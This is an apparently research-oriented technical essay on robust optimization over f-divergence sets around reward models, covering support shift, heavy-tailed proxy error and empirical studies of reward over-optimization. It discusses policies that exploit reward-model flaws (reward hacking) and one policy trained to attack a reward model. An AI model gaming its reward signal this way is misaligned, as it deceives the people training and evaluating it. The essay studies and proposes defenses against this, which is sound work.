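*f-divergence Inequalities* credits the upper bound to Vajda. *Csiszár indices and interpolating copulas* proves it for general probability measures, where "mutually singular" replaces disjoint supports. Two distributions are mutually singular if some event has probability one under the first and zero under the second. For continuous outputs, this means a point mass is at the maximum distance even from a uniform distribution whose support contains it.

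The maximum divergence is 1 for total variation, 2 for squared Hellinger and $\ln 2$ for Jensen–Shannon. At those radii the robust problem becomes classical robust optimization over all possible outputs. For reversed KL and Neyman's chi-squared, $f(0)$ is infinite, so no ambiguity set of finite radius includes a policy that always produces N. Under the likelihood interpretation of reversed KL, this is because a source that produces only novel outputs could not have generated the sample.

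The total variation set of radius 0.05 does contain some policies with a small novel share, such as the one that produces N 5% of the time and otherwise follows the nominal probabilities. The robust value for that set, 0.62, therefore bounds this policy's mean error of 0.614.

With open-ended text, however, few policies have a small share of novel outputs if the set is centred on a training sample, because almost any long response is novel. Even the reference policy, answering the same prompts again, would be at nearly the maximum total variation distance from its own sample. A radius large enough to cover the reference policy would also cover almost every other policy, even one that writes gibberish.

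### Adding and dropping outcomes

Love and Bayraksan distinguish between suppressing and popping outcomes. A divergence can suppress an outcome if $f(0)$ is finite, and it can pop one if the recession constant is finite. The two properties are independent, so there are four types of divergence.

| | Can suppress | Cannot suppress |
|---|---|---|
| **Can pop** | Total variation, squared Hellinger, Jensen–Shannon | Reversed KL, Neyman chi-squared |
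| **Cannot pop** | KL, Pearson chi-squared | J-divergence |

J-divergence is the sum of KL and reversed KL. Love and Bayraksan do not list Jensen–Shannon, but both of its limits are finite. Reversing a divergence's arguments swaps the two properties, so KL and reversed KL are in opposite corners. The disjoint-support result follows from the same classification. A policy that always produces N moves all the probability from A, B, C and D to N, so an ambiguity set with a finite radius can include it only if the divergence can both pop and suppress.

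An ambiguity set may allow positive probability on many outcomes that have zero nominal probability, but Love and Bayraksan prove that the worst distribution in the set can give such probability only to the scenario with the highest loss, or to several if they tie. If N's error were 0.3, the total variation set would still contain policies that produce N, but the worst distribution would instead add probability to D, whose error is 0.5.

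In one of their special cases, the set contains every distribution that keeps at least a share $1-\beta$ of each nominal probability and puts the rest anywhere. Its robust value is $1-\beta$ times the nominal mean plus $\beta$ times the largest loss anywhere. With $\beta = 0.1$, the robust value in the example is $0.9 \times 0.12 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.108$.

When data are scarce, the worst-case distribution can give an unseen outcome a large probability. In their electricity planning problem, Love and Bayraksan removed the only observation of the costliest scenario but kept the scenario on the list of possibilities. This left five observations of the other five scenarios. The 95% radius for reversed KL was then 1.107, and the worst-case distribution gave the missing scenario a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.78 when they had observed it once. They could calculate this because they already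 knew what the scenario would cost.

When scenarios come strictly from observation and there is little theory about the problem, they suggest a divergence that cannot pop. A developer with a set of compared responses and no theory of the remaining outputs is in that situation, so their advice implies using KL or Pearson's chi-squared. This is sensible for planning, since popping is of little use without a loss to assign to the new outcome. For reward optimization, it again gives a guarantee that ignores N.

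### The curse of support shift

Researchers in robust reinforcement learning have encountered the same difficulty and proved its consequences. An agent trains in one environment, such as a simulator, and must then act in another that may respond differently. The ambiguity set surrounds the training environment's transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after an action. The agent looks for a policy whose total reward is high in the worst environment in the set. The set contains environments rather than distributions over outputs, but a total variation set again allows transitions that never occur in training.

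Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024, revised July 2026) call the problem the "curse of support shift" in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*. Their hard instance has a good state and a bad state. Each episode lasts three steps and starts in the good state. The agent earns 1 per step in the good state and nothing in the bad one. During training, the good state always leads back to itself. In the bad state, one action leads to the good state with probability $p$ and the other with a smaller probability $q$. The two versions of the problem differ only in which action is better.

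The worst environment in a total variation set of radius $\rho$ sends the agent from the good state to the bad one with probability $\rho$, so the agent's action in the bad state matters. But the agent never visits that state during training, and its data are the same in both versions. Choosing the wrong action there lowers the worst-case reward by $\rho(p-q)$ per episode. Any rule therefore has an average loss of at least $\rho(p-q)/2$ per episode in one of the two versions.

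Regret is the sum of these losses over $K$ episodes, measured against the best robust policy. With $p = 0.9$, $q = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.1$, it is at least 20 after 1,000 episodes and at least 200 after 10,000. Lu and colleagues extend the construction to longer episodes of $H$ steps, where the regret grows in proportion to $\rho H K$. In a learnable problem, regret would grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss would go to zero.

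A different kind of data would help where more training doesn't. The hard instance becomes easy if the agent can sample what follows any state and action it chooses, or if it has a dataset that already covers the bad state. The equivalent for a reward model would be having people judge the new outputs.

Lu and colleagues also point out that earlier studies of total variation sets in this field defined the distance in a way that implicitly required absolute continuity. Their own definition drops this requirement, so their formula for the worst expected reward contains the lowest value of any state, visited or not. This term corresponds to $L$ in the total variation formula above.

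To make learning possible, Lu and colleagues assume that this lowest value is zero, which they call "vanishing minimal value". In the worst case, a share $\rho$ of the probability then moves to a state worth nothing. They prove that the worst expected reward equals $1-\rho$ times the worst over a different set, which only reweights the next states seen in training and raises no probability by more than a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$. Under the same assumption, their algorithm's regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{K}$.

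A simpler condition that implies it is that the environment has "fail-states", which give no reward and which the agent can never leave. In an inventory problem that Lu and colleagues study, the fail-state is an emergency state for excessive backlogs. The agent doesn't need to learn what to do in a fail-state because no action there makes a difference. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that fail-states also ensure that the worst environment is never more likely than the training environment to move from a given state and action to a state that isn't a fail-state, so any such state that is rare in training stays rare in the worst environment.

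The assumption is reasonable in a game that a player can lose at any moment. For reward models, it would mean knowing the largest proxy error over all possible outputs, which is plausible if scores are clipped but hard to justify otherwise.

Several papers from 2025 still depend on it. In *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, Zheng and Lin (2025) prove a similar linear lower bound for games with several players, then assume vanishing minimal value. They defend the assumption with examples such as soldiers in battle and hospital patients, who may die on any day. *ORVIT* (2025) says that work on online robust learning generally relies on structural assumptions such as fail-states, and asks whether an algorithm could do without them.

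*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) assumes fail-states for total variation but not for KL, which it describes as free from the support issue. KL does avoid the issue, but only because a KL set excludes every environment that could reach a state impossible in training. In Lu and colleagues' two-state example, the agent would stay in the good state forever in every environment within a KL set of any finite radius. It would have no regret, even though it would not have learned what to do in the bad state.

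Instead of assuming fail-states, He et al. assume that the worst environment visits no state far more often than the training environment does. They use this assumption for total variation, KL and chi-squared sets. In the two-state example, the largest ratio between the two visit frequencies is infinite. They also construct problems in which this ratio is finite but grows exponentially with the number of actions, because a crucial state is extremely rare in training and fairly common in the worst environment. Any learner then needs an exponential number of episodes, even with a KL set and even though every state that matters has positive probability in training.

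## Zero probability or very small probability

The support argument assumes that N has zero probability under the nominal distribution. Whether its probability is zero or only very small depends on which distribution is at the centre of the ambiguity set. The difference matters a great deal for a KL set.

### Three possible centres

A developer who wants to guard a reward model against optimization could centre the set on any of these distributions:

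- the training sample, meaning the responses that people compared
- the population from which those responses came, which may combine several language models or several versions of one
- the reference policy

The population and the reference policy coincide if people compared the reference policy's own responses, but often they compared other responses. For example, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on an existing public set of comparisons, fine-tunes a small Qwen model on a different dataset, and then optimizes the Qwen model using the reward model.

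Developers usually penalize a policy $\pi$ for its KL divergence from the reference policy $\pi_0$. Its divergence from the population $P$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, P) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\ln \frac{\pi_0(y)}{P(y)}\right].$$

The penalty limits only the first term on the right. The other term can be large even before training changes the policy, for instance if the reference policy produces a lot of code and the comparisons contain hardly any.

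### The softmax objection

A language model's softmax layer never gives a token (a word or piece of a word) zero probability, because it exponentiates a score for each one. Every policy is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to the reference policy. If responses also have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and every policy lies within some finite KL radius of the reference policy. The support argument fails as stated, because it assumes that optimized policies produce outputs to which the reference policy gives zero probability. Such outputs exist only if the developer samples from the reference policy with a rule that discards unlikely tokens.

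But a positive probability can be too small to matter in practice. If some kind of response has probability $s$, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ independent samples is $1-(1-s)^n$, which is tiny when $s$ is far below $1/n$. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One trained model solved 48 questions that its starting model had failed in at least 1,024 attempts each. With an untruncated softmax, the starting model would still have given correct answers to those questions positive probability.

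### What a rare event costs

A KL set around the reference policy allows rare outputs, but moving most of the probability to them requires a large radius. By the same calculation as for the sample's worst outputs, moving all the probability to an event with nominal probability $p$ requires a KL divergence of at least $\ln(1/p)$ nats. For an event with a probability of one in a million, that is 13.8 nats.

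Suppose the reference policy produces A to D in almost the same proportions as before, and N once in a million responses. The table compares the robust values for two KL sets, one centered on a sample that lacks N and the other on the policy itself.

| KL radius (nats) | Robust value, sample at centre | Robust value, policy at centre | Probability of N in the policy's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
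| 0.1 | 0.192 | 0.249 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.295 | 0.633 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 0.376 | 1.07 | 9.4% |
| 2.303 | 0.5 | 2.14 | 20% |
| 13.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 100% |

So the robust value over the set around the policy does depend on N's error, and at a radius of 13.8 nats the set includes the policy that always produces N. A set that large also includes the reference policy conditioned on any other event at least as likely as N, so its robust value is at least the mean error over the worst millionth of the reference policy's outputs.

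*Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* gives the same lower bound for any share $\alpha$ of the outputs when the radius is $\ln(1/\alpha)$. The robust value is often close to this bound. For normally distributed errors, the mean of the worst millionth is 4.95 standard deviations above the overall mean, and the robust value is 5.26 above. A radius large enough to cover very strong optimization therefore gives a bound roughly equal to the mean error of the worst millionth of outputs, which may be too high to be useful.

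Calculating the bound also requires the errors of those outputs, and a developer would normally estimate them from a sample. Among 30,000 responses from the reference policy, the chance that even one belongs to a given one-in-a-million event is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{30{,}000} \approx 0.03.$$

The other 97% of the time, the event lies outside every KL set around the sample, even though it lies inside the 13.8-nat set around the policy that produced the sample, so the estimated robust value leaves out the event's error. A 95% chance of seeing the event requires about three million responses. Generating them may be affordable, but measuring proxy errors also requires people to judge them.

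### Classes of outputs and single strings

These calculations use the total probability of a class of outputs. The probability of an individual string would be misleading, because every long string is improbable. If a 200-token response averages one nat of negative log-probability per token, its probability is $e^{-200}$. A policy that always gives this response is 200 nats from the reference policy, even if the response is ordinary. But a policy that always uses a trick found in one in a million of the reference policy's responses, and otherwise words its answers as the reference policy would, is only 13.8 nats away. Wu's group likewise add up the probability of all correct answers to a question.

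In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token sequences that the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model Llama 2 7B-chat. A policy that used this string 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but its mean reward would be less than 0.03 higher.

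With the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats, a policy could produce only responses from the highest-scoring 1.6 millionths of Llama's output, which Kwa and colleagues say would raise the reward far more than that string would. An optimizer with a KL penalty is therefore unlikely to favor it. The calculation doesn't rule out an exploit that many strings share, since their total probability could be vastly larger than any one string's.

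### Dangerous policies at a small radius

A policy can be inside a small KL set and still do harm. Giving probability $s$ to an event with nominal probability $p$ costs at least

$$s \ln\frac{s}{p} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-p}$$

nats. With a radius of 0.1 and $p$ equal to one in a million, the largest possible $s$ is about 1.2%, or 12,000 times the nominal probability. If N's error were 1,000 instead of 10, a policy within 0.1 nats of the reference policy could have a mean error of about 12.

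Making an event rarer lowers its maximum probability in the ambiguity set surprisingly little. At the same radius, an event with a probability of one in a billion can receive at most 0.7%, and one in a trillion 0.5%. Pearson's chi-squared divergence is much stricter. With a radius of 0.1, it allows the one-in-a-million event only 0.03%, and doubling the radius raises this to 0.045%.

For KL, the largest share falls roughly in proportion to $1/\ln(1/p)$. The danger therefore depends on whether errors grow faster than $\ln(1/p)$ as outputs become rarer. Kwa and colleagues prove a theorem about this using the standard definition of a heavy-tailed distribution, one for which

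$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{at}\,\Pr(e > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0.$$

A distribution of errors is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. If the nominal distribution is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for every positive radius the KL set contains distributions with arbitrarily large means.

The proof moves a little probability to very large errors. Write $p_t$ for the nominal chance that the error exceeds $t$, pick any constant $c$, and give that event a total probability of $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the mean error, since the errors involved all exceed $t$. For large $t$ the cost is at most about

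$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{p_t}.$$

By the definition of a heavy tail, $\ln(1/p_t)$ is eventually smaller than $at$ for any positive $a$, so the divergence falls below $ac$. Since $a$ can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero while the increase in the mean does not.

For example, suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$ under the nominal distribution. A policy that gives a probability of 0.001 to errors above 10,000 has a mean error of more than 10, but its KL divergence from the nominal distribution is only about 0.02 nats. A policy that gives a probability of 0.0001 to errors above 100,000 also has a mean error of more than 10, with a divergence of about 0.0024 nats.

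Risk researchers already knew of this weakness. *What's in a ball?* (2015) objects that when the nominal model is heavy-tailed, even arbitrarily small KL sets include implausible models with infinite expected values. Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. If the proxy error is heavy-tailed and the true quality is not, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, while its responses are no better than the reference policy's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

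When tails are light, meaning they fall at least exponentially, the robust value is finite at every radius and approaches the nominal mean as the radius shrinks. This follows from the dual formula for KL, whose expectation is then finite for large enough $\lambda$. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

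Independence is a strong assumption, and they think real reward models violate it. It isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. For instance, if errors are large only for middling responses, selecting for extremely high scores picks middling responses that the model overrates.

### Measurements of reward tails

A reward model with a limited input length can receive only finitely many strings, so it has a largest error and its errors cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat an error distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over that range.

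In 2024 they used the Starling reward model to score 16,000 Llama responses. They also scored sequences of random tokens with both Starling and a smaller reward model based on Pythia 1.4B. Scores on Llama's responses looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores on random tokens, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They concluded that the reward models were consistent with light-tailed error, though they had measured rewards, not errors. Because a sample of 16,000 gives little information about outputs much rarer than one in 16,000, they also searched for high-scoring strings, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

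Later, *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the reward tail separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses to each, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But its rewards run from 0 to 1, and it uses "heavy" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum, so these results don't test the theorem's condition.

Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They trained a policy to attack one of these models by feeding it token sequences without first turning them into text. With a KL penalty, the policy's rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the score from a second reward model, which they used as a stand-in for true quality, rose and then fell.

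The experiment shows that a reward model can look well behaved on ordinary text and still give extreme scores to outputs that an optimizer finds. It does not show that the theorem's condition holds, because these rewards came from the optimized policy and the theorem concerns the error's distribution under the reference policy.

When they replaced the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, the two scores tended to rise together, and the second levelled off instead of falling. Rényi divergences of order above 1 penalize large probability ratios more heavily than KL does. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is Pearson's chi-squared divergence, so the result is consistent with a chi-squared set allowing a rare event much less probability than a KL set does.

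### Why small sets around a sample work in statistics

Statisticians have a good reason to use small f-divergence sets around a sample, even though such sets can exclude the distribution that generated it. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) demonstrates this with a newsvendor who orders 30 units when demand is exponentially distributed with mean 20. The set contains only reweightings of the $n$ observed demands, within a reversed KL radius of $1.92/n$, so it cannot contain the true distribution, which is continuous.

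Lam calculated the smallest and largest mean loss in the set and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. With 50 observations, the true mean loss fell between these two values in 94.5% of repetitions, close to the intended 95%. With 20 observations, it did so in 91.9%.

Lam also tested demand that takes finitely many values, using the larger radius that makes the set a 95% confidence region for the whole distribution. The resulting interval contained the true mean loss more than 99% of the time, so it was wider than necessary. The radius is larger because it accounts for all the unknown probabilities in the distribution, whereas the mean loss is a single number. The interval is correct as long as the set contains reweightings of the sample with mean losses above and below the true one.

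Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, prove similar results for smooth f-divergences in general. For a KL set whose radius $\rho$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, their expansion gives

$$V(\rho) \approx \bar{\ell} + \sqrt{2\rho\,\operatorname{Var}(\ell)},$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the mean loss in the sample. Setting $\rho = 1.92/n$ turns the square root into 1.96 standard errors, the usual margin for a 95% confidence interval.

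These results qualify the premise that a guarantee covers a distribution only if the distribution is in the set. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) states, for a different kind of set, that containing the true distribution is sufficient but not necessary for a valid bound. When the set excludes the true distribution, the bound needs another justification. Here, the observations came from the true distribution, so their mean is probably close to the true mean. This justification does not apply to an optimized policy, because the observations did not come from it.

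In the example, the errors of A to D have a standard deviation of about 0.147. With 100 sampled outputs in the nominal proportions, the upper bound is about 0.149, and with 10,000 it is about 0.123. Both are sensible bounds on the reference policy's mean error of 0.12. The policy that always produces N has an error of 10, so more data tightens the bound but doesn't make it more relevant to that policy.

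Very rare, very large errors can make the bound fail even for the distribution that generated the sample. If N's error were a million, the reference policy's true mean error would be about 1.12, but 99% of samples of 10,000 would not contain N and would give a bound near 0.123. The theorems are still correct because they hold in the limit as the sample size grows, and a sample of 10,000 is far too small for an error this rare and this large.

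Lam also shows how to enlarge the set so that the bound holds for every decision at once, which lets an optimizer choose the order quantity after seeing the data. But the demand distribution must not depend on how much the newsvendor orders, whereas optimizing a policy changes the distribution of outputs. The theory of Duchi and colleagues extends to some kinds of dependent data, but again only if the underlying distribution does not change over time.

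Papers often state this limit explicitly. Kuhn and colleagues define out-of-sample performance as performance on new samples from the same true distribution, and their survey excludes guarantees for a different target distribution. *DARC* (2026), on how a language model chooses among candidate responses, calculates a chi-squared radius that shrinks as the sample grows. It warns that this radius reflects estimation error, a different source of uncertainty from the one robust optimization usually addresses.

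A developer could try to extend the statistical argument to an optimized policy by reweighting. If the sample came from the reference policy, multiplying each observed error by $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ and averaging gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's mean error. This works well when the ratios are moderate. For a policy that concentrates on a one-in-a-million event, the ratio is a million for every output in the event. Even if all those outputs have the same error, the standard error of the estimate from 30,000 samples is nearly six times that error.

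## Do optimized policies leave the reward model's training data?

The last premise of the support argument is that optimized policies produce outputs that have zero probability under the distribution at the centre of the ambiguity set. This is almost always true if that distribution is a finite sample, and never true if it is an untruncated softmax model. Experimenters therefore have to replace "zero probability" with something they can measure, and their answer depends on what they choose. Policies do drift toward responses that are very unlikely given the reward model's training data, and the reward model is less accurate on those responses. But policies much less often solve problems that the starting model failed thousands of times.

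### Responses that the training data make unlikely

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that a reward model that is accurate on held-out comparisons may be inaccurate on an optimized policy's responses. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this effect directly in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*.

Human judgements of every response would have cost too much, so Dai's group followed common practice and treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as true quality. The gold model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 57,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The group used it to relabel 30,000 examples, then trained smaller proxy models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on the new labels. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate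 language model, Alpaca-7B, to raise the proxy's score.

Each proxy also learned to predict the next token in its training responses. It assigns probability $\beta(a \mid s)$ to token $a$ after the text $s$. Dai and colleagues define a token as supported if $\beta(a \mid s) > 0$, and a response as unsupported if it contains even one unsupported token. Since a softmax never outputs zero, in practice they treat a token as unsupported if its probability is below $10^{-4}$.

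They paired each response from training with the starting model's response to the same prompt, and checked whether the proxy and gold models scored the same one higher. The two models agreed on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses, about the same as the proxy's accuracy on test data, but on only 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones. Those figures come from one run. Repeats with two other random seeds gave 71.56% for supported and 62.25% for unsupported responses in one, and 74.81% and 59.01% in the other. Random guessing would give 50%, so the proxy was much less accurate on unsupported responses but still better than chance.

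The share of unsupported responses grew during training. The average number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply as over-optimization set in, with the proxy's score still rising while the gold score fell.

Response length could account for part of that rise. Suppose tokens below the threshold together have a 0.1% chance of appearing at each step. A 100-token response would contain at least one of them 10% of the time, and a 500-token response 39% of the time, even if the policy's choice of words had not changed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy's responses did grow to nearly the maximum length.

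The accuracy gap may also have more than one cause. The averages cover whole training runs, and unsupported responses were more common late in a run, when the policy had been exploiting the proxy for longer. By then the proxy probably scored almost every new response above the starting model's, so its accuracy would mostly reflect how often the gold model did the same. The gold model is also a trained reward model and may score strange text incorrectly. If both models scored the same response too high, the experiment would count the proxy as accurate.

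Agreement also doesn't measure the size of the proxy error. A proxy that orders 58% of pairs correctly might be wrong about the rest by a little, or by 10 points like the reward model that overrates N in the running example.

### Training that avoids unsupported tokens

Dai and colleagues propose a remedy called Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO). It changes the value function, which estimates how much reward to expect after adding a given token. For a policy $\pi$, BSPO defines the value as

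$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\!\left[Q(s',a')\right] & \text{if } \beta(a \mid s) > 0, \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the proxy's reward, $s'$ is the text after adding $a$, $a'$ is the next token, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The first line is the standard definition. The second line gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value, whatever reward the proxy would give the finished response. Training makes high-value tokens more likely, so the policy learns to avoid unsupported ones.

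If the value estimates are exact, each update produces a policy that uses only supported tokens. For such a policy, the supported tokens have the same values as in standard training, so the penalty doesn't distort the choice among them. Dai's group proves that the policy then improves until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

"Best" here means the highest proxy score. If we treat A to D as the supported outputs in the running example, BSPO excludes N but allows a policy that always produces D, whose error is 0.5. BSPO in effect imposes absolute continuity with respect to the training-data model, up to the threshold. It changes the policy to fit the support, whereas robust optimization would have to enlarge the ambiguity set to cover the policy.

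Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with standard reinforcement learning, a KL penalty, a method that holds the proxy's score near a chosen limit, and two ensembles of four reward models, one using the lowest score and the other subtracting a penalty for disagreement. For all three proxy sizes, BSPO's gold score kept rising and ended highest, while most of the other methods over-optimized. They suggest that the ensembles failed because several reward models can overrate the same unfamiliar response.

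They also tried KL penalties of different strengths. With those penalties, the gold score began to fall at KL distances from the starting policy where BSPO's gold score was still rising. This makes sense if closeness to the starting policy is a poor substitute for closeness to the reward model's data.

In another experiment, they trained a reward model on the original UltraFeedback labels and used GPT-4o in place of human judges. The table gives each trained policy's win rate against the starting model.

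| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score in an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

This avoids relying on a gold reward model, but GPT-4o is still a model, and Dai and colleagues say the method needs further tests in real settings. They also point out that the method can't correct a reward model that learned preferences badly, and that prompts unlike any in the training data may have no supported responses.

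BSPO worked about equally well with thresholds of $10^{-4}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$. It improved more slowly at $10^{-3}$, which may exclude acceptable tokens, and at $10^{-7}$, which may admit tokens that the training data do not support.

### Familiar tokens and familiar responses

A token-by-token definition of support can give odd results. A 200-token response in which each token has probability 0.0002 is supported, because every token is above the threshold, although the response's total probability is about $10^{-740}$. A response with one token at probability 0.00009 and the rest certain is unsupported, even though it is far more probable. A policy could also use ordinary words to exploit the reward model in a way that appears nowhere in the reward model's training data.

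*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how unfamiliar a whole response is. Its reward model is trained to convert each response into a list of numbers that keeps what predicts human preferences and discards the rest. The paper then measures how far each optimized response's numbers are from those of the starting model's responses, using the Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations and accounts for correlations between the numbers.

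Miao's group tested four language models on 15 datasets. Responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward model to get a high score) were consistently far from the starting model's, while other optimized responses stayed close. This evidence, which doesn't depend on rare tokens, supports the idea that severe over-optimization leads to unfamiliar outputs. But the distances are measured from the starting model's responses, not from the responses people compared to train the reward model. A large distance also doesn't show that the starting model had zero probability of producing a response. The group flags a response if a normal distribution fitted to the starting model's responses would produce one that extreme less than, for example, 1% of the time, so about 1% of the starting model's own responses would be flagged too.

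A reward model can also stay accurate on new outputs as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language model as a judge to train Qwen3-1.7B on questions with an answer key. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, none of which the judge had seen during calibration, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy. However, the run was short, the policy was small, and answers with a key are probably easier to judge than open-ended responses.

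### Questions gained and lost

Researchers usually test whether a policy does things that its starting model could not by sampling both models many times. Wu and colleagues define a model's empirical support as the questions for which it gives at least one correct answer in a fixed number of attempts. They used between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question in most comparisons and 256 in some. Unlike exact support, empirical support depends on the number of attempts.

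The table compares several trained models with their starting models.

| Trained model | Both solve | Only trained model | Only starting model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| OLMo-2 1B (math only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

ProRL-1.5B-v2 could solve 48 questions that its starting model could not, but it lost the ability to solve 175 others. Losses exceeded gains for every model that Wu's group tested, although the differences were small for the larger models. The trained models became much more reliable on questions that they and their starting models could both solve. An earlier version of ProRL solved 96% of hard graph-coloring problems on its first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved all of them when given 2,048 attempts.

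Chance explains some of these changes. If a question's success probability is exactly $1/n$ for both models and each model gets $n$ attempts, the question will look like a gain 23% of the time and a loss 23% of the time. But chance would add gains and losses in roughly equal numbers, so it can't easily explain why ProRL lost 127 more questions than it gained.

When a policy stops finding a solution, that solution's probability has not necessarily fallen to zero. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) studied a number puzzle for which a program can list every solution. Between steps 50 and 275 of one training run, the policy's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5% to 29%, while the share of all solutions it found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%.

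Most of the change came at the start of an answer. The policy now rarely began some groups of solutions, but it could still complete them. When Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operation for these groups, the policy completed a solution in the right group 21% of the time, compared with 2% without help.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) found a similar pattern in one run with Qwen3-14B. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell from 0.667 to 0.633. On a test of 30 problems, that drop would be one problem.

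Training on new data doesn't always cause this narrowing. Wu and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model with supervised examples and another with reinforcement learning, using the same dataset for both. On Minerva, a benchmark of 272 math questions, the supervised copy gained 28 questions and lost 18, while the reinforcement learning copy gained 12 and lost 34.

### Solutions the starting model effectively never finds

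Other experiments have found much larger gains. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings using a known set of rules, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reducing a long string to the correct symbol within 256 tokens. The hardest problems were too long to solve one rule at a time.

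The starting model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, so its average chance of success on them was below about one in 11,000 per attempt, with 95% confidence. After training, the policy reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rewriting steps into one, although its pretraining data contained no examples of this. Because the rules were known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could check each step. The policy mostly used valid combinations rather than invalid shortcuts that happened to give the right answer. They found a similar effect with Qwen3-4B on a task about simplifying logic circuits.

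A policy that always solved those 32 problems would have an average KL divergence of at least 9.3 nats from its starting model.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B at first solved none of the test problems in one family within 128 attempts, but solved all of them after several stages of training. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained with a different objective solved three problems from a 2025 mathematics competition that neither the starting model nor a model trained with a standard method had solved.

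*KARL* (2026) found that a trained search agent did better in two attempts than its starting model did in sixteen. This is weaker evidence of a new ability, because a model with a 5% chance of finding a solution on each attempt will miss it in all sixteen 44% of the time.

Differences in training budget may explain much of the disagreement. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key, usually works. Sometimes the lock has changed and the player must switch to another tool, such as a hammer. The study controlled how often the pretraining data showed this switch at the right time.

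The training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so it can reinforce the switch only if at least one attempt in the group uses it and wins. When the switch appeared in at most one in 232 relevant pretraining decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. At the one-in-232 rate, 15 of 20 runs learned it when trained four or eight times as long. The researchers could calculate a run's expected number of successful groups before training began, and a run had about even odds of learning the switch when that number was 35.

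In one run, the policy never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching to that tool on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from other obstacles to change tools after repeated failures. Training can therefore raise the probability of an output the policy never sampled, because the same parameters determine its behavior in many situations.

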